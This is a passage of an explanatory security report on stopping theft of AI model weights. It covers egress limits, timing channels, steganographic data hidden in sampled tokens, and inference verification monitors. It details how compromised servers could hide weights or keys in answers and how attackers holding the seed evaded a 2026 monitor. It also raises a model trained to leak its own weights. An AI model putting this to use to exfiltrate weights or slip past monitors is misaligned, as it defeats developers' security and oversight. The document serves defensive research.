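An egress limit therefore works best if no copy of the weights, even an encrypted one, is within a thief's reach. The SL5 draft makes copies harder to steal by requiring large transfers to travel on encrypted physical media. It also requires each accelerator in a weight enclave to keep its keys in a separate secure component that the host computer cannot read. Replacing keys regularly doesn't protect a copy that a thief already has, since the old key still decrypts it.

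An adapter is a small set of changes that specializes a model for one task. If a company runs a public model with a private adapter, the adapter is the only part worth stealing. Rinberg puts the typical size of an adapter at 10 to 200 megabytes. If a team sends out a gigabyte a day and the limit is set at that rate, a 100-megabyte adapter could leave in 2.4 hours.

Research ideas can be even smaller. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some need tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit into a few sentences. The report notes that such insights lack a natural "size defense". Experts at RAND's workshop said that even some of the most important ones could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

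Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, whereas a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it, but it can improve every model they build afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge of training methods into compartments so that few people know all of it. An egress limit does little to protect this knowledge, because it is also in employees' heads, documents and laptops outside the enclave. The slow channels of the Orange Book matter again for these secrets, because a whole training program can leak in about two days at 100 bits per second.

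### Paths around the limited link

An egress limit applies only to data that passes through the device that enforces it. If a less trusted program shares an accelerator with the model and has its own network connection, a Trojan horse can signal stolen data to that program through the shared hardware. The program can then send the data out over its own connection, where the device doesn't count it. Every machine that shares hardware with the weights therefore has to be behind the same limit.

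The total also has to include traffic unrelated to answering users, such as maintenance, backups, error logs and software updates, though Greenblatt thought that an operator could keep this traffic very small. The acknowledgments that the servers return for incoming data have to be counted too.

The company that owns the data center may have other ways to reach the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights can be no more secure than the cloud companies that host them. The claim is disputed, and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, left a note on the post. But a customer's software egress limit on a provider's servers can't restrain someone at the provider who can change that software or copy the machine's storage.

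A thief with access to the storage can also bypass the network and carry the weights out, because a terabyte fits on a small drive. Greenblatt proposed one entrance to the data center, thick walls, and searches of everyone who leaves. The SL5 draft bans wireless devices from rooms with protected information and requires radio shielding around the racks that process the weights. Its exception for large transfers on physical media needs particular care, because those drives are supposed to leave the enclave.

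The device that limits the link may count the content of messages but miss information in their timing. Suppose a server sends 1,000 messages a second and can send each one at any of 1,024 distinguishable moments. Each choice conveys ten bits, so the timing adds about 10,000 bits per second to whatever the limit allows. That is too slow to matter for a terabyte, which would take 25 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would leak in a fortieth of a second. The device can prevent this by sending data at fixed times and filling any gaps with meaningless data, so that the server no longer controls when anything leaves.

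An attacker who has taken over the servers can also leave the weights in place and use the model there, without the company's usual monitoring. Greenblatt considered this less harmful than losing the weights, but still a serious problem. An egress limit restricts only how much text the attacker receives, and any limit high enough for the service to work would let through a few pages of dangerous instructions.

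## Data hidden in a model's permitted output

An AI service's answers are a legitimate channel, like the bill in Lampson's note, and a compromised server could hide stolen data in their wording. Hiding data in an ordinary-looking message is called steganography. A thief can use as much output as the egress limit allows. Lampson's customer masked the bill by working it out independently. A user cannot do this with the model's answers, but the company can, by running a second copy of the model.

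### The capacity of sampled text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries or more. The server then picks one at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. Suppose the text so far is "Tomorrow will be" and the model considers three tokens:

| Token | Probability | Random numbers that select it |
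|---|---|---|
| warm | 50% | 0 to 0.5 |
| cold | 25% | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| wet | 25% | 0.75 to 1 |

An honest server draws a random number between 0 and 1 and returns the matching token, so 0.62 gives "cold". Many servers instead add a random amount to each token's score and return the token with the highest total, which produces the same probabilities. A compromised server can use the stolen data to choose the token. The sentence makes sense whichever token the server picks, and if it picks each token as often as the model's probabilities dictate, the text also looks statistically normal.

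Such a choice can carry at most H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* bits of data, where *p* is the probability of each token and H is the entropy of the choice. For the three tokens above, H is 1.5 bits. If one token has probability 1, H is zero. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that existing methods can almost reach this limit. Natural text can hide roughly one bit per token, judging by how far text compressed in Fabien Roger's experiment.

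A filter that examines only the text cannot close this channel. It can reject long strings of digits, or text to which a reference model assigns low probability, but a careful attacker can avoid both. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 proof that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some method can hide data in text that passes any practical filter almost as often as ordinary text does, although the method may be slow to run.

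### Recomputing answers from the seed

A server generates its random numbers from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence. Anyone with the seed, the prompt and the model can therefore work out which token the server should have picked. If the seed gives 0.62 in the example, the correct token is "cold". "Warm" would read just as naturally, but it would be a sign that something had gone wrong.

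Checking answers this way is called inference verification. Rinberg and colleagues propose the following system:

1. A gateway between the model's servers and the users records every prompt, answer and seed, along with the versions of the model and software.
2. A separate verification server picks some of the recorded answers at random.
3. It runs each prompt and recorded answer through a trusted copy of the model. One pass gives the probabilities at every position in the answer.
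4. It uses the seed to work out the correct token at each position and compares it with the recorded one.
5. If they differ, it estimates how likely an honest server would have been to produce the recorded token. It flags the implausible ones for the security team.

The verification server runs the recorded answer through the model instead of generating a new one, which keeps the context the same at every position. In a newly generated answer, a single different token would change the context for every token after it. For example, if one version has "the cat sat on" and the other "the cat sat beside", their next words are no longer comparable.

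### Rounding and the number of acceptable tokens

Two machines running the same model can produce different outputs even when neither has been tampered with. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that commercial services can give different answers to the same prompt even when they always choose the most probable token instead of drawing one at random.

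The usual cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001. Accelerators add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they are processing together.

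The resulting errors are tiny, but they can shift the boundary between two tokens. If the boundary between "warm" and "cold" moves from 0.5 to 0.4998, a draw of 0.4999 gives "cold" instead of "warm". *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 98% of tokens matched when answers were recomputed with the same seed. Where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three candidates.

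The verifier has to accept any token that rounding could plausibly have produced. If it accepts *n* tokens at a position, the attacker's choice can carry at most log₂ *n* bits, which is zero for one token and one bit for two. If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, an answer can hide an average of 0.02 bits per token, about a fiftieth of what natural text could otherwise hide. As with an egress limit, this bound holds however the attacker encodes the data.

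### The limit measured in 2025

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls the server that runs the model and can change every outgoing answer. An outside accomplice can write the prompts and may know the seeds. The attacker has no side channels and cannot steal the hardware.

Their defense also works only if the verification server is honest, the gateway's records are complete and protected from tampering, and the attacker can't predict which answers the verifier will check. The attacker also must not control the seeds, because the choice of seed could carry data.

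They tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. The verifier put each token into one of three classes:

| Class | Meaning | Most data it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Rounding could plausibly explain the token | log₂ of the number of acceptable tokens |
| Suspicious | Rounding is an unlikely explanation, but the model ranked the token among its top candidates | 3 bits, if the cutoff is the top eight |
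| Dangerous | Rounding is an unlikely explanation, and the model ranked the token lower | About 16 bits |

The ranking compensates for a weakness in the plausibility score, which gave the worst possible value to about 0.1% of honest tokens from the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

For that model, verification reduced the data an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the maximum. If a service sends out a terabyte of text a day, stealing a terabyte of weights would take more than 200 days instead of one, hence the claimed 200-fold slowdown.

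The one-day figure assumes that stolen data can replace the entire text, but the answers would then be gibberish, which a simple filter would catch. A thief who must write natural text at about one bit per token would already need 16 days, so the slowdown is closer to twelvefold. A thief who sends the full terabyte would still need at least 200 days, but compressing the weights tenfold would cut that to 20 days.

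The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1% of tokens, but its list of contributions gives 0.01%. At 0.01%, about one honest 500-token answer in 20 would contain a false alarm. At 1%, nearly all of them would, and the security team could not investigate each one.

The measured limit also comes from ordinary prompts. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that prompts chosen to make the model's next token less predictable reduced the slowdown from 200-fold to between 60- and 118-fold. A verifier could respond by adjusting its thresholds to each token's predictability.

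Neither Rinberg and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service. A small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which could give an attacker more acceptable tokens to choose from.

Verification also assumes that the model itself is sound. If someone had trained the model to reveal its own weights, the trusted copy would produce the same answers, so the verifier would find nothing wrong.

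### Combining evidence from many answers

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of answers from honest servers, depending on the model. An alarm that judges each token separately will therefore eventually go off on honest traffic, while a patient attacker can keep every token unremarkable. The paper's method combines evidence across answers and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

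The monitor counts an answer as unusual if it contains a mismatch at a position where the correct token was well ahead of the next candidate, since rounding is then an unlikely explanation. The operator first measures how often this happens in honest answers and calculates a cautious upper estimate, *q*. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and, after each answer, multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q).

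*A* is 1 if the answer is unusual and 0 if not. The monitor uses only earlier answers to set λ, which controls how much each new answer changes the score. If *q* is 10% and λ is 2, an unusual answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8. When 10% of answers are unusual, the average factor is 1. Six unusual answers in a row would raise the score from 1 to about 480.

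The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. On honest traffic, the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair or unfavorable game and has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the possibility that *q* is too low, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, even if monitoring never stops. The full method averages seven scores, each with a different threshold for how far ahead the correct token must be.

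This guarantee holds only if later honest traffic resembles the traffic used to measure *q*. New hardware, new software or a different mix of prompts could invalidate it. The operator also has to take the measurements before anyone compromises the server.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four models against attackers with and without the seed. Those without it don't know which token the verifier expects, while those with it can make changes only where rounding might explain them. The last two columns show the highest leak rate tested for attackers with the seed.

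| Model | Without the seed: median answers before an alarm | With the seed: bits leaked per token | With the seed: runs with an alarm within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor caught the attacker who lacked the seed in every run and raised no false alarms. Attackers who had the seed almost always went undetected on all four models if they leaked about 0.01 bits per token or less. Each set of 1,000 runs reused the same 250 answers, so the percentages are little guide to how results would vary between real services.

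Leaks mostly went unnoticed on two of the four models, OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. On honest traffic, their tokens failed to match three to four times as often as the other two models' tokens, which made leaks harder to detect. Most frontier models use this design, but four models are too few to show that it is the cause.

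An operator with more data could probably set a stricter test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues estimated *q* from only 125 honest answers. With so few, their formula gives an estimate of 5.6% even for a type of mismatch that never occurred, so an attacker could cause that mismatch in one answer out of 18 without the score tending to rise. With 12,500 honest answers, the estimate would fall to about 0.06%.

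They also tried the three-class method from 2025, set to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token. The alarm went off in at least 98% of honest runs and in none of the runs by attackers without the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had let operators decide how to combine tokens, so this result is evidence against one simple alarm rule, not against the limit on hidden data.

### Large and small secrets

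The table compares a terabyte of weights with a 256-bit key at the rates discussed so far, assuming that the service produces 500 billion tokens a day (a terabyte at two bytes per token) and that every answer carries stolen data.

| Hidden bits per token | Situation | Tokens for one terabyte | Time for one terabyte | Tokens for one key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Any token allowed | 500 billion | 1 day | 16 |
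| 1 | Natural text, no verification | 8 trillion | 16 days | 256 |
| 0.08 | Limit measured in 2025 | 100 trillion | 200 days | 3,200 |
| 0.03 | Leak missed by the 2026 monitor on one model | 270 trillion | 18 months | 8,500 |

At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need 18 months to extract all the weights, or less than two months with tenfold compression. The key would take only about 8,500 tokens, which is about 31 answers at the average of about 280 tokens that Qwen3-30B-A3B produced in the test. The 250 answers in a run that raised no alarm could have carried eight keys. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their method does not protect small secrets.

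### The cost of checking

The verifier can find a large theft by checking only a small sample. If a fraction *p* of answers carry stolen data, the chance that *k* random checks include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 1% of answers carry hidden data, 460 random checks have a 99% chance of including at least one of them, whether the service produced a million answers or a billion. Recognizing a subtle leak takes more evidence. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that a service sending 500 million answers a day would need to check about 108,000 of them, or 0.02%, to include 1,000 altered answers. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than writing it, because a model typically processes finished text three to ten times as fast as it writes new text.

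Checking so few answers does not protect a key, because a thief could put the whole key in one answer, which would have only a 1 in 5,000 chance of being sampled. To stop this, the verifier would have to check every answer before release, an option Rinberg and colleagues mention.

Checking everything would take a lot of computing when prompts are long. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) cites averages of about 5,400 tokens per prompt and 600 per answer, and the verifier has to process both. At the speeds above, checking everything would take about 50% to 85% as much computing as the service itself, unless the verifier could reuse its work on repeated prompts.

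Removing the doubt about rounding also tightens the limit. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that rounding errors in common NVIDIA systems are mostly repeatable. A verifier can reproduce the calculation exactly, provided the operator records the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the system divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya reproduced the calculations of a model with four billion parameters, using ordinary processors to imitate the accelerators.

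With exact reproduction, only one token is acceptable at each position, so a checked answer cannot hide data in its choice of tokens. The operator would have to replace any software that adds numbers in an unpredictable order. A compromised server might also gain a little freedom by choosing how many requests to process together, so the verifier could not simply rely on the operating conditions that the server reports.

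Other developers change the calculation so that machines running the model correctly produce the same output. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that recalculates tokens in a consistent order and releases them only after this check. But *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that answers can still differ between types of accelerator and that the leading remedy slows the service.

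A company may want verification even if it does not expect theft, because the same checks find software faults. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and went unnoticed for weeks. Their method reliably detected several simulated faults, usually within a few thousand tokens.

### Outputs that verification does not cover

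Verification works only on text that the company can recompute from a prompt and seed, which rules out error logs, backups and files that developers copy. Rinberg and colleagues therefore also recommend egress limits and strict access controls. They would also let an answer leave only if it matches an incoming request, so that a compromised server cannot start sending data on its own.

The verification server needs protection too, since it holds another copy of the weights. It has to send little more than its verdicts, so the company can give it a much lower egress limit than the servers that generate the answers.

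An answer can also carry data in its timing or size, so the gateway needs the same fixed schedule and padding as an egress limiter. Rinberg and colleagues advise companies not to give users the model's token probabilities or let them choose the seed. The attacks in the 2026 tests relied on an accomplice receiving those probabilities, which some commercial services withhold. A slower code could work without them. However, customers need to know the seed to verify that a provider is running the promised model, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers let customers set it.

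Verification does not prevent distillation, in which an outsider trains a new model to imitate an existing model's answers. The outsider does not need a compromised server, and every answer passes the check because the model produced it. A company can make distillation harder by limiting how many answers each customer receives and how much information comes with them.
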